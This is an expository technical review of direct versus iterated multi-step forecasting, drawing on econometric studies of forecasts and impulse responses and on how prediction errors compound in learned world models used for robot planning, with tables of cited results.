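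Iterating these richer models usually gave the best results for output, employment, construction and interest rates, but it failed badly for prices, wages and money. Pesaran and colleagues measured each method's bias, its tendency to forecast persistently too high or too low, by squaring its average error. For prices, wages and money, with 20 years of data and AIC, the iterated factor model's squared average error two years ahead was 1.24 times the entire MSFE of a simple single-series benchmark, compared with 0.25 times for the direct factor model. Iteration therefore amplified a fault several times over in this group. In the other four groups, the ratio was 0.14 for the iterated model and 0.22 for the direct one, so direct forecasts are not always less biased.

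A small squared average error doesn't show that the one-step model is right. In the noisy-signal example the one-step model is wrong, but the iterated forecast's errors are positive as often as negative, so their average is zero.

Pesaran and colleagues conclude that misspecification has to be "quite large" before direct forecasting is more accurate. In one of their simulations, the target depends on one factor, which depends on a second, which depends on a third. A shock to the third factor takes three periods to reach the target, so a procedure that selects predictors for one-step accuracy is unlikely to include that factor. Even so, direct forecasting was more accurate only in some versions of the simulation. With 240 observations and a highly predictable target, its MSFE three periods ahead was about 10% lower (4.89 against 5.44), but six periods ahead there was no gain. When the target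 was hard to predict, iteration was slightly better at both horizons.

### Forecasts that assume a future path

Central banks often ask what will happen to inflation if interest rates follow a particular path over the next two years, and regulators ask what a given recession would do to banks' losses. Both questions call for a conditional forecast, which takes the future values of some variable as given. This is the usual forecasting task closest to evaluating a plan, where the planner assumes a series of actions and predicts the result.

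Forecasters nearly always produce these by iteration. They first forecast inflation and interest rates together with a vector autoregression. Then they correct the inflation forecast for each month in which the assumed interest rate differs from the predicted one:

conditional forecast = ordinary forecast + sum over months i of g(i) × (assumed rate − predicted rate in month i)

The weights g(i) come from the estimated model. The direct alternative is a single regression of inflation h months ahead on today's data and every interest rate along the path. It needs no model of how interest rates behave.

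McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, compared direct and iterated forecasts on 121 US monthly series. They drew 2,000 pairs of variables and forecast each variable given the other's actual path. They did this for the period that Marcellino and colleagues had studied, for 2003 to 2016, and for 2003 to 2016 again with models estimated only on data from 1984 onwards. The table shows the average ratio of direct to iterated MSFE at 12 months.

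| Estimation data from | Forecast period | All variables, 4 lags | All variables, 12 lags | Prices, wages, money, 4 lags | Prices, wages, money, 12 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1979–2002 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1959 | 2003–2016 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 1984 | 2003–2016 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Only the first row agrees with the earlier study, because after 2002 the iterated method lost its general advantage, and using 12 lags no longer made it competitive for prices, wages and money. This has little to do with assuming a path, since in ordinary forecasts of the same group with 12 lags, the 12-month ratio fell from 1.03 in the first sample to 0.79 in the last. McCracken and McGillicuddy also tested 150 three-variable systems of the kind central banks use, each with one real, one nominal and one financial variable. For nominal variables two years ahead, with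 AIC and data from 1984 onward, the direct MSFE averaged less than half the iterated one.

These later comparisons all cover the same 14 years, which include one very unusual recession, and many share a variable, so the thousands of ratios provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. With 12 lags, the last row of the table, the direct forecast was significantly better on a simple test in only 3.4% of cases for prices, wages and money.

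The reason direct forecasting improved is also unclear. Marcellino and colleagues had noticed a slight improvement in the second half of their forecast period and attributed it to the growing amount of data. More data can't fully explain the improvement, because direct forecasting also gained when McCracken and McGillicuddy dropped all data from before 1984. They then checked whether the one-step models had become more misspecified and found fewer signs of misspecification than before, though it is harder to detect in the shorter, later sample. They suggest that economic series became harder to predict during the calm decades after 1984, and that the simpler direct regressions work better when little is predictable.

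A plan differs from these forecasts in two ways. McCracken and McGillicuddy assumed paths that really happened, whereas a planner may consider a series of actions unlike anything in the data. A conditional forecast also treats the path as evidence about the economy rather than as a decision. Central banks tend to raise rates when they expect inflation, so a forecast that assumes high rates may predict high inflation, even if raising rates lowers it. A planner needs to know the effect of a change that was not a reaction to the outlook.

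### Estimating the response to a shock

Economists estimate such effects by isolating shocks, such as an interest-rate rise that nobody could have predicted from the available data, and tracing what happens in the following months. The path of effects is called an impulse response. Since Christopher Sims's work in 1980 they have usually estimated it with a vector autoregression (VAR), feeding the shock into a one-step model and iterating. In 2005 Òscar Jordà introduced local projections, which are the direct method. For each horizon h, the economist fits a separate regression

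y(t+h) = constant + θ(h) · shock(t) + controls + error

and θ(h) is the estimated response after h months.

For years economists argued about whether local projections or VARs identified the right effect. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Local Projections or VARs?* that Plagborg-Møller and Wolf settled this in 2021 by showing that both methods estimate the same response, given unlimited data and enough lags. With p lags, the two methods nearly agree up to horizon p, because a model with p lags captures well how values up to p months apart are related. Beyond that horizon, the VAR extrapolates. This helps explain why using 12 lags removed the advantage of direct forecasting at 12 months in the 2006 comparison.

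VARs and local projections can give very different estimates in real samples with the few lags that economists normally use. Montiel Olea and colleagues re-estimated four well-known applications, on the effects of monetary policy, taxes, government purchases and technology. At horizons beyond a year, the standard error of a typical VAR estimate was about 0.4 times that of the local projection. The two estimates often differed by much more than the VAR's standard error.

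A VAR with too few lags can misestimate the response to a shock. In a series with persistence 0.85, where a tenth of each shock hits again one period later, the true response to a shock of 1 is 0.81 after two periods and 0.22 after ten. A one-lag VAR would estimate 0.76 and 0.26 even with unlimited data, so its estimated response starts too low and fades too slowly. With four lags, Montiel Olea and colleagues found almost no bias over the first four periods in samples of 240, but the VAR's estimates then varied as much as the local projection's.

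Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2021), in *Local Projections vs. VARs*, compared the methods on thousands of simulated economies designed to resemble US data. Local projections had less bias but, at medium and long horizons, much more variance. They concluded that economists should prefer VARs or local projections with shrinkage unless they care overwhelmingly about bias. Montiel Olea and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, accept the finding about accuracy but still recommend local projections, or VARs with very many lags, because economists report confidence intervals as well as estimates.

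### Why intervals favour the direct method

A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It covers the true value 95% of the time only if the estimate is centred on it. The standard error measures scatter, not bias, so a precise but biased method produces narrow intervals around the wrong value.

Montiel Olea and colleagues derive a limit on how bad this can get. Let T be the number of observations and M the share of the variance of the one-step model's errors that earlier shocks explain. In a correct model M is zero. For small faults in large samples,

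bias / VAR standard error ≤ √(T · M) × √(r² − 1)

where r is the local projection's standard error divided by the VAR's. They work through a case with 100 observations, a VAR standard error 0.4 times the local projection's, and an M of 1%. The bias can then reach 2.29 standard errors.

The same formula gives the estimate's accuracy and the interval's coverage for other values of M. The values in the table are for the most damaging form of the fault.

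| M | Bias, in VAR standard errors | VAR mean squared error ÷ local projection's | Coverage of the VAR's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.16 | 95% |
| 0.25% | 1.15 | 0.37 | 79% |
| 1% | 2.29 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 2% | 3.24 | 1.84 | 10% |

When M is 0.25%, the VAR's mean squared error is 63% lower than the local projection's, but its interval misses the truth about one time in five. At 1%, the two methods are equally accurate, and the VAR's interval misses nearly two times in three. The local projection's interval covers the truth about 95% of the time in every row, because its bias is close to zero and its large standard error matches how much its estimates actually vary. Lower variance can offset some bias in mean squared error, but not in coverage, where a smaller standard error makes the same bias more harmful.

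Faults of this size are easy to miss because, in the simplest case, an M of 1% means a correlation of 0.1 between successive one-step errors, which is about one standard error in a sample of 100. Most faults will do less harm than the worst case, though Montiel Olea and colleagues see nothing economically implausible about the worst case. They also note that, without further assumptions, no method can be more precise than local projections in large samples. A short VAR therefore gains precision only by assuming that the response beyond its lags follows the pattern the model imposes.

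Direct estimation can also be biased unless the regression controls for at least the previous value of the series and anything else that strongly predicts the outcome or the shock variable. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that without the lagged control, a local projection has a bias about as large as its standard error, just as the short VAR does.

The argument applies most strongly to intervals around an estimated effect. A forecast interval also has to allow for future shocks, which are often much larger than the error in the coefficients, so a bias of two standard errors in a coefficient may barely change how often the interval contains the outcome. Someone who wants to know whether an action helps, and how sure to be, has more reason to use the direct method than someone who only wants to forecast next year's inflation rate.

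### Neural forecasting

In *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data*, Łapiński and Ziółkowski (2025) report a much larger gain, averaging 33% over iterating the same combination of models. They combined simple growth averages, regressions, exponential smoothing and an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. But their "direct" method retrains the models along the way on data extended with the models' own earlier forecasts, so it isn't really direct. Those forecasts contain no information that the original data lacked, so it is hard to see why training on them should help, and the gain may come from some other difference between the two procedures. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether neural networks forecast better directly or by iteration.

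## How prediction error grows inside a learned world model

World models are usually neural networks. Unlike the linear models behind most of the economic evidence, they may shrink an input error in one situation and magnify it in another. There is therefore no simple exact formula for how their errors build up, but there is a simple upper limit on the accumulated error.

### The rollout bound

Suppose a robot carries out a fixed series of actions while a world model predicts the results. Let e(k) be the distance between the predicted state and the real one after k steps. The upper limit on e(k) depends on two properties of the model. One is ε, its largest one-step error when it starts from a real state. The other is its sensitivity L, defined so that the model's predictions from two states a distance d apart are at most L · d apart.

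During a rollout, the model makes its next prediction from the predicted state. A prediction from the real state would differ from this one by at most L · e(k), and would itself miss the real next state by at most ε. Adding the two gives

e(k+1) ≤ L · e(k) + ε

If the rollout starts from the correct state, repeated substitution gives

e(k) ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

In *Beyond a single latent space*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) base the training of a current world model on this recursion. The table shows what the recursion implies for three values of L.

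| L | Bound after 50 steps, ε = 0.01 | Steps until the bound reaches 0.5, ε = 0.01 | Steps until the bound reaches 0.5, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | never | never |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 19 | 42 |

At L = 0.9, old errors fade, and the bound never exceeds 0.1 however long the rollout. At L = 1, the errors add up. At L = 1.1, the first error alone can grow from 0.01 to more than 1 by step 50. At that rate, making the model ten times more accurate only about doubles the number of usable steps. Errors accumulate multiplicatively only when L is above 1, though *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes small errors in iterated models as accumulating that way.

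### Why stability matters more than the bound

The bound is a worst case because it assumes that every new error points in the same direction as the old ones and that the model multiplies errors by the full factor L at every step. If L is 1 and errors of 0.01 are equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical total after 50 steps is 0.07, compared with a bound of 0.50.

The bound can be far too high even when errors line up. For example, suppose a linear system has two variables, position and speed. At each step the new position is 0.9 times the old position plus the old speed, and the new speed is 0.9 times the old speed. An error in speed also causes an error in position, so L is about 1.53, and with ε = 0.01 the bound after 50 steps is about 30 million. The largest possible error is about 1.0, because both variables decay and an error in speed affects position only temporarily.

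The long-run behaviour of a linear system depends on its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of its matrix. Each further step eventually multiplies a deviation by this factor, which is 0.9 in the example. When the spectral radius is below 1, the system is stable and old errors shrink toward zero.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, tested an estimate of L on models of networks, such as agents connected to tools. They multiplied a measure of how densely the network is connected by the largest possible magnification in each layer of the model. When every node was linked to every other, the estimate was 225, but none of the three runs diverged, and the median error after 32 steps was the lowest of the seven network types. On networks with a few heavily linked hubs, the estimate was 24, and all three runs diverged. A likely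 reason is that their basic model rescales the connections before using them, and the estimate doesn't account for this rescaling.

Their analysis of networks whose links change is more useful. There, the model predicts both the state of each node and the links between nodes, and errors in either prediction affect the other. Suppose each part on its own multiplies its error by 0.9 at every step, and a fifth of each part's error is also added to the other's. The combined factor is 1.1, so the errors can grow even though each predictor is stable on its own.

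An older experiment with a toy racing car shows how small the difference between a stable and an unstable model can be. In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues fitted a linear model to the car's position on a slot track, measured from 0 to 1. The standard method produced an unstable model with a spectral radius of 1.0122, and retraining made it stable by lowering the radius to 0.9986. The two models had almost the same typical error over 50 steps (0.0125 and 0.0120), but over 300 steps the error was 0.54 for the original model and 0.03 for the retrained one.

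Lowering L doesn't always improve the model, though. If a real ball near the top of a hill rolls left or right depending on a tiny difference in its position, an accurate model has to be just as sensitive. Direct prediction doesn't help either, because a small error in measuring the starting position also ruins a direct forecast.

### What changes when part of the state is hidden

In *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked out which of three predictors is best for stable linear systems with actions: an ordinary one-step model, a one-step model with a multi-step loss, or a direct predictor with separate coefficients for every step ahead. All three use only the latest observation and the planned actions.

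The direct predictor has far more coefficients to learn than the one-step model. With two state variables, one action per step and a horizon of 20, it has 880 and the one-step model has 6. Part of the reason is that Somalwar and colleagues let the direct predictor use all 20 actions to predict every state, including states that come before some of those actions. They could have set the coefficients that link actions to earlier states to zero.

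If the observations contain the full state without measurement noise, all three predictors approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, and their excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations. The ordinary one-step model has the smallest excess error, followed by the one-step model with a multi-step loss and then the direct predictor. As in economic forecasting, the direct predictor comes last because it ignores the links between horizons and its targets contain noise from several steps. The one-step model with a multi-step loss has only the second problem. Actions widen the gap because the part of the excess error that comes from estimating their effects is H times as large for the direct predictor, where H is the horizon.

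For a single variable without actions, the gap disappears as persistence approaches 1, which matches the nearly equal variances at persistence 0.99 in the economic example. With several variables, the gap can remain because some of them may still fade quickly. In two-variable simulations with a horizon of 5, the gap didn't shrink when one variable's persistence stayed at 0.75 and the other's rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.9.

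The ranking of the three predictors reverses when part of the state is hidden or the measurements are noisy. Some error then remains even with unlimited data. This error is smallest for the direct predictor, as Findley's result for economic forecasts would suggest, and largest for the ordinary one-step model. The one-step model trained with a multi-step loss falls in between because it uses the best rule that iterating a single step can produce.

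One of their examples uses the position-and-speed system from above, with random shocks to both variables. The forecaster sees only a noisy measurement of position. The true system's spectral radius is 0.9, but the fitted one-step model's is 0.99. The hidden speed keeps pushing the position in the same direction, so the position seems to decay much more slowly over one step than over longer periods. The table gives the large-sample errors, scaled so that always predicting the average has an MSFE of 1.

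| Horizon | Iterated coefficient | Direct coefficient | Iterated MSFE | Direct MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 1.31 | 0.99 |

The iterated forecast is nearly perfect one step ahead, but by 20 steps it is worse than predicting the average. A hidden speed makes the forecast fade toward the average too slowly, which is more damaging than the overly fast fading that measurement noise alone caused. Robots have many such hidden variables. For example, a single camera image doesn't show how fast an object is moving.

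The result depends on the model using only the latest observation. Two successive positions give a rough estimate of speed, so a world model that has a memory or takes in several frames should have less of this bias, as extra lags helped in economic forecasts. Somalwar and colleagues also simulated one nonlinear system with 300 observations and horizons from 5 to 25. The methods ranked in the same order as in the linear theory, whether the full state was observed or part of it was hidden.

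### Better predictions do not always give better control

Somalwar and colleagues then used the predictors to control a system through model predictive control (MPC). The controller planned 20 steps ahead, looking for small actions that would keep the predicted observations close to zero. It then applied the first action, took a new measurement and planned again.

With the full state observed, the ordinary one-step model predicted most accurately and led to the best control. The one-step model with a multi-step loss predicted better than the direct predictor but led to worse control. Somalwar and colleagues prove that the ordinary one-step model beats the one with a multi-step loss, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with the horizon, but they have no theorem about how the direct predictor compares in control.

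Two tests hid part of the state. In the first, the variable that the controller measured had a persistence of 0.6, and the ordinary one-step model failed to give a stabilising controller when there was little data. In the second, the persistence was 0.75, and only the direct predictor gave a stabilising controller. This second system is stable when left alone, so the controllers based on the other two models typically did worse than doing nothing.

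The reason is probably how actions enter the system. In the tests with the full state, an action changes the second variable, which changes the first one a step later. If the same was true here, an action took two steps to show up in the measurement. An ordinary one-step regression would then find no effect of the action apart from sampling noise, and a controller built on that noise could push in the wrong direction. A multi-step loss detects the effect, but the model's one-step form forces the effect to begin immediately, so the controller overreacts. The direct predictor can represent the effect correctly because it has a separate coefficient for each delay.

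Somalwar and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that the direct predictor is more accurate in the long run, which brings the controller closer to the ideal one. The second is that a multi-step loss puts more weight on the slowly fading movements that a controller most needs to get right. The second explanation can't be complete, because the one-step model with a multi-step loss failed too.

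### Training a model on its own outputs

In the rollout bound, ε measures the model's error on real states only. The model's behaviour on wrong states, including ones that could never occur, affects the bound through L. Ordinary one-step training, also called teacher forcing, always gives the model real states as inputs, so it reduces ε but does little to control L.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) illustrates the problem with a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from the current image alone. A single image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model can't reliably predict the bullseyes, although it can predict everything else perfectly. In a rollout it soon draws a bullseye incorrectly. That image is unlike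 any in the training data, so the model makes more mistakes on it, and after a few steps whole targets disappear. This model has the lowest possible one-step error for its type but is useless for planning. Another model of the same type makes the same errors on real images but recovers when given a faulty one.

Talvitie's remedy from 2014, Hallucinated Replay, looks for the second kind of model. It runs the model and the real environment side by side with the same actions, and trains the model to predict the real next state from its own faulty current state. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, adapted the idea to recorded data. Their method, Data as Demonstrator, is the one that made the slot-car model stable. It works as follows:

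1. Fit an ordinary one-step model.
2. Start the model from the first state of each recorded run and let it predict the rest.
3. Pair each predicted state with the real state that came one step later, and add these pairs to the training data.
4. Fit the model again, repeat the process, and keep the version with the lowest error on separate recordings.

For example, if the model places the car 2 cm ahead of its real position, the new pair trains the model to predict the car's real position at the next step. The method guarantees that, after enough rounds, the model's error on its own predicted states is close to that of the best single model for all the states collected. This guarantee is only reassuring if a good single model exists, and there may not be one when the added pairs contradict each other.

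Talvitie also showed that the approach can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a coin is flipped at the first step and then stays as it landed. A perfect model might predict tails in a rollout while the recorded coin landed heads. The resulting training pair trains the model to predict heads after tails. From many such pairs, the model wrongly learns that the coin is flipped again at every step. Talvitie's positive results therefore assume a deterministic environment and actions chosen without looking at the state. Under those conditions, the error on the model's own outputs gives a tighter bound on the error in predicted rewards than the usual one-step error does.

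Recent video models avoid the coin problem by changing the training target. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator for self-driving cars trained with a method called Self Forcing. During training, the model generates a stretch of video from its own earlier frames. The loss compares the distribution of generated videos with a target distribution, so each video doesn't have to match a particular recording. A rollout in which the coin lands tails would be acceptable, as long as tails comes up about as often as it does in the target distribution.

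Other current systems prepare the model for imperfect inputs more directly. *FeelWorld* (2026), which covers robots that combine vision and touch, trains the model on rollouts and adds small random noise to its inputs, sized to resemble the model's own prediction errors. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learns inside a world model. The world model's training objective is also meant to stop errors from accumulating.

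### Multi-step losses in current world models

Many current world models predict one step at a time but are trained with a multi-step loss. Training backpropagates each error in a rollout through the earlier predictions. Data as Demonstrator doesn't do this, because it treats the predicted states as ordinary inputs. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the one-step and multi-step losses so that the model doesn't lose too much one-step accuracy.

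The gains from training on rollouts can be much larger than in economics. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compared training on rollouts with teacher forcing on ten recorded episodes from a four-legged robot. Teacher forcing was slightly better one step ahead, but after 368 steps its error was 5.9 times as large, and the rollout-trained model had the lower error in all ten episodes. In a longer training run, the teacher-forced model was 1.66 times worse than assuming that the robot stays in its last known state, while the rollout-trained model was 2.8 times better. Even slight instability is harmful over so many steps, since an early error that grows by 1% per step becomes 39 times as large.

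Longer training rollouts are not always better. Zhao and colleagues tested their model on a task in which an agent uses images to navigate between two rooms. When the goal was 100 steps away, the agent reached it in 32% of attempts after training with one-step predictions, 69% with five-step rollouts and 37% with ten-step rollouts. These are averages over three runs on a single task, so the best length may well differ on other tasks, but the drop between five and ten steps is large.

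With L = 1.1, the squared rollout bound is 254 times as large at step 10 as at step 1, so errors at later steps can dominate the loss. Zhao and colleagues therefore give later steps exponentially smaller weights. With five-step rollouts, this raised success from 54% with equal weights to 69%. The ten-step rollouts also used decreasing weights, so equal weighting doesn't explain their poor results. Perhaps the ten-step loss was harder to minimise, since multi-step losses can be hard to minimise even for simple economic models.

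It is often hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the training loss. LeWorldModel is a small world model that predicts compressed descriptions of images. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced its one-step loss with a multi-step one, and success on a navigation task rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. But they also trained the model to estimate which states are reachable within a given number of steps, which may account for much of the gain.

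In all of these results, though, one-step accuracy is a poor guide to long-range performance. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports that improving a world model's one-step accuracy helped planning only at first. Across tasks, the largest improvements in accuracy brought the smallest improvements in planning.

### Predicting several actions at once

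The remaining remedies feed predictions back less often. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) trains a separate function for each horizon. The third function, for example, takes the real starting state and three actions, and predicts the state after the third action. No function receives a predicted state as input. But if the agent chooses its actions based on the state, it still needs predicted states to choose later actions, so a bad prediction can lead to the wrong action.

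Asadi and colleagues derived upper limits on the error in predicted total reward. An early error by a one-step model counts many times because it affects every later state, while an error in a direct prediction counts once. Over eight steps, direct prediction reduces the main term of the limit from 28 units to 7. A usually smaller term, which comes from learning the effects of actions, stays the same. In three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, the direct model matched or outperformed the one-step model with a lookahead of up to eight steps.

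Training took H times as much computation, although the whole experiment took less than twice as long. Eight steps is also a short horizon by current standards. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the difficulty of learning H separate models as a drawback of this approach and favours diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a complete sequence of states.

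A diffusion model can share what it learns across all the steps in a segment, and it doesn't use one finished prediction within the segment as the input for the next. According to *World Models*, a system called Diffusion World Model performed 44% better than one-step models on a set of simulated walking and running tasks. To go beyond one segment, the model still has to start from the last state it predicted, so if that state is wrong, the next segment starts from the error. In a 100-step rollout, a model that predicts segments of ten steps starts from its own prediction nine times, compared with 99 times for a one-step model.

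Hierarchical models also reduce the number of times a prediction is fed back in as input. Zhao and colleagues' system adds a second model that predicts the result of a whole group of actions in one step. The system uses this model to choose intermediate goals and the ordinary model to work out the individual actions. For goals 100 steps away, adding the second model raised success by between 4 and 24 percentage points on five tasks. Both models still run on their own predictions, and taking larger steps didn't remove the need for a multi-step loss. Success on the two-room task rose from 48% with one-step training for both models to 92% with multi-step training for both.

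Long rollouts are still unreliable. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a LeWorldModel-style model's predictions began to drift from recorded robot movements after about 50 steps, and by step 100 they were badly corrupted in all three examples from the longest tasks. A newer training method reduced the drift, though the comparison rests on a few examples judged by eye. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 200 papers and concludes that world models still can't reproduce long sequences as dependably as traditional simulators. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* finds that several remedies reduce compounding errors but none eliminates them.

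## What planning adds to prediction error

A world model's errors do more harm in planning than in forecasting. If the model is unbiased, a forecast for one course of action is right on average. But a planner predicts the results of many courses of action and carries out the one that looks best. Plans that the model overestimates are more likely to be chosen, so the chosen plan tends to do worse than predicted, even with an unbiased model.

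### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a delivery robot compares several routes, each with a true score of 10 points. The model's prediction for each route has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the robot takes the route with the highest prediction. The table shows the average result. In the last two columns, the routes' true scores also vary around 10, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

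| Routes compared | Equal routes: predicted | Equal routes: real | Unequal routes: predicted | Unequal routes: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 12.3 |

When the routes are equally good, searching more of them only finds larger prediction errors. When the routes differ in quality, a high prediction is due half to real quality and half to error, so searching more routes helps half as much as the model predicts.

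Searching can even do harm if the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose 90 of 100 routes use familiar streets and would earn 10 points, and the model's predictions for them are off by about 1 point. The other ten cross an area that the training data hardly covers. They would earn 8 points, but their predictions are off by about 3. An unfamiliar route then has the highest prediction about half the time. The route the robot chooses has a predicted score of about 13 points but earns about 9 on average, which is less than the 9.8 that a route picked at random would earn.

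Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) call this problem model exploitation in *When to Trust Your Model*. It can also arise from how a planner measures distance to the goal. Many planners look for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal in the model's compressed representation of the world. Li and colleagues, who worked on LeWorldModel, point out that such a planner may choose a path that looks short in that representation but that no real sequence of actions can follow.

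A direct model doesn't feed its predictions back in, but errors of the same size would mislead the robot just as much. Iteration still matters because errors usually grow along a rollout, so a search over long rollouts has larger errors to select from.

### Keeping rollouts short

An influential answer from 2019 was to use only short rollouts and start each one from a real state. The method of Janner and colleagues trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as follows:

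1. Act in the real environment and record what happens.
2. Fit several models to the records.
3. Pick many recorded states and roll each one forward k steps with the current policy, drawing each prediction from a randomly chosen model.
4. Improve the policy on these predicted steps, then start again.

A 1,000-step task therefore never needs a 1,000-step rollout. Janner and colleagues derived a limit on how much less reward a policy can earn in reality than in the model. If each later reward counts for γ times the one before, the part of the limit due to model error is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)² for full rollouts and to k/(1 − γ) for rollouts of k steps. When γ is 0.99, the ratio of the first to the second is 99 to k. The limit also has a term for starting rollouts from states that an older policy visited. With cautious assumptions, the limit is smallest at k = 0, which means not using the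 model at all. Janner and colleagues based their case for short rollouts on measurements showing that models trained on more data also predicted better for new policies.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best results came from raising the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On a four-legged robot, the method matched in 300,000 real steps what a leading model-free method achieved in 3 million.

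Janner and colleagues found little sign of exploitation. On Hopper, predicted rewards closely tracked real ones, and across all their tasks the predictions tended to be too low, the opposite of the pattern in the table. They credit the short rollouts. Switching between models at random probably helped too, since an action that looks good only because of one model's error will stop looking good when another model is used.

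The method makes no detailed predictions beyond k steps. For later rewards it relies on a separately learned estimate of how much the policy will earn from each state, which also has errors. The method also needs a steady supply of real states to start from. *When to Trust Your Model* uses the same k everywhere at a given stage of training, whereas *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adjusts the length based on where the model seems accurate.

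### Planning again after every step

Model predictive control keeps the search but limits how long the planner relies on any one prediction. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a typical version. At every step, the planner

1. draws 100 random action sequences, each K steps long;
2. uses the world model to predict the states that each sequence would lead to;
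3. scores each sequence by how close its predicted states come to a target;
4. keeps the ten best, draws 100 new sequences resembling them, and scores those, for three rounds in all;
5. executes the first step of the average of the final best sequences, observes the result and starts again.

Every rollout starts from a real observation and runs for only K steps. This requires 300 rollouts for every step the robot takes. If an action is irreversible, the next observation comes too late to help. Observations also correct the state but not the model, so a model that predicts too good a result for a certain kind of push may do so again at the next step. The planner also cannot account for anything that happens after step K.

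### Rollouts that stop short of the goal

That last limit mattered most in the experiments of Alrasheed and colleagues. Their world models combine an existing image encoder, which turns camera images into lists of numbers, with a small predictor that learns how actions change those numbers. The main tests used 16 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. An expert program completes each task in 16 to 53 steps, typically about 33.

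They tested how far ahead the models could guide a choice of actions by taking moments from successful expert runs and ranking the expert's next actions against 100 random sequences. The target was the image from a later moment in the same run. They called the ranking reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. They compared five encoders this way on four of the tasks, which involve doors and drawers. With five-step rollouts, the ranking was reliable only for targets up to five or ten steps away, depending on the encoder.

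A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend this range. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range from five steps to ten for the most consistent encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, but training on rollouts of up to 20 steps did not extend it further. Longer rollouts during planning did help. The table shows the share of random sequences that beat the expert's, using V-JEPA 2.1 on the same four tasks.

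| Rollout during planning | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.5% | 5.2% | 32.9% |
| 10 steps | 0.5% | 0% | 15.7% |
| 20 steps | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

A short rollout fails here because the score works only if every good action brings the scene closer to the target. A robot may first have to move its hand away to get a grip, and a five-step rollout can end before that detour brings the scene any closer. In a drawer-closing task with the target 20 steps away, about three quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

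Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. With five-step rollouts, success across the 16 tasks still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to 20 steps ahead. With the learned model and V-JEPA 2.1, it fell from 76% to 40%. Prediction errors may therefore have lowered success by about 16 percentage points with the near target and about one point with the distant one. The comparison is rough because the simulator-based planner measured distance using true positions, while the learned-model planner used image features.

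In the next test, the planner had to complete whole tasks, mostly with only an image of the finished task as its target.

| Target | Rollout | New observations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished task | 5 steps | none after the first | 23% |
| Finished task | 5 steps | every step | 30% |
| Finished task | 30 steps | none after the first | 36% |
| Finished task | 30 steps | every step | 52% |
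| Finished task, with fewer candidates | 30 steps | every step | 47% |
| Expert's state about 5 steps ahead | 5 steps | every step | 76% |

Replanning from real observations added 7 points with five-step rollouts and 16 with 30-step rollouts. A 30-step planner without feedback did better than a five-step planner that received every result. The longer rollouts took six times as much computation, but the 30-step planner still reached 47% when it used fewer candidates to match the five-step planner's computation.

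Some planning failures that look like compounding error therefore come from rollouts too short to reach the goal. An engineer who blames compounding error would shorten the rollout, which made planning worse in these tests. Lengthening the rollout first is an easy way to check whether it was too short.

Compounding error still matters in long enough rollouts. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps away, lengthening rollouts from five to 20 steps raised the success rate from 17% to 37% with the learned model and from 4% to 55% with the perfect simulator. Prediction errors probably account for part of the gap between the two at 20 steps.

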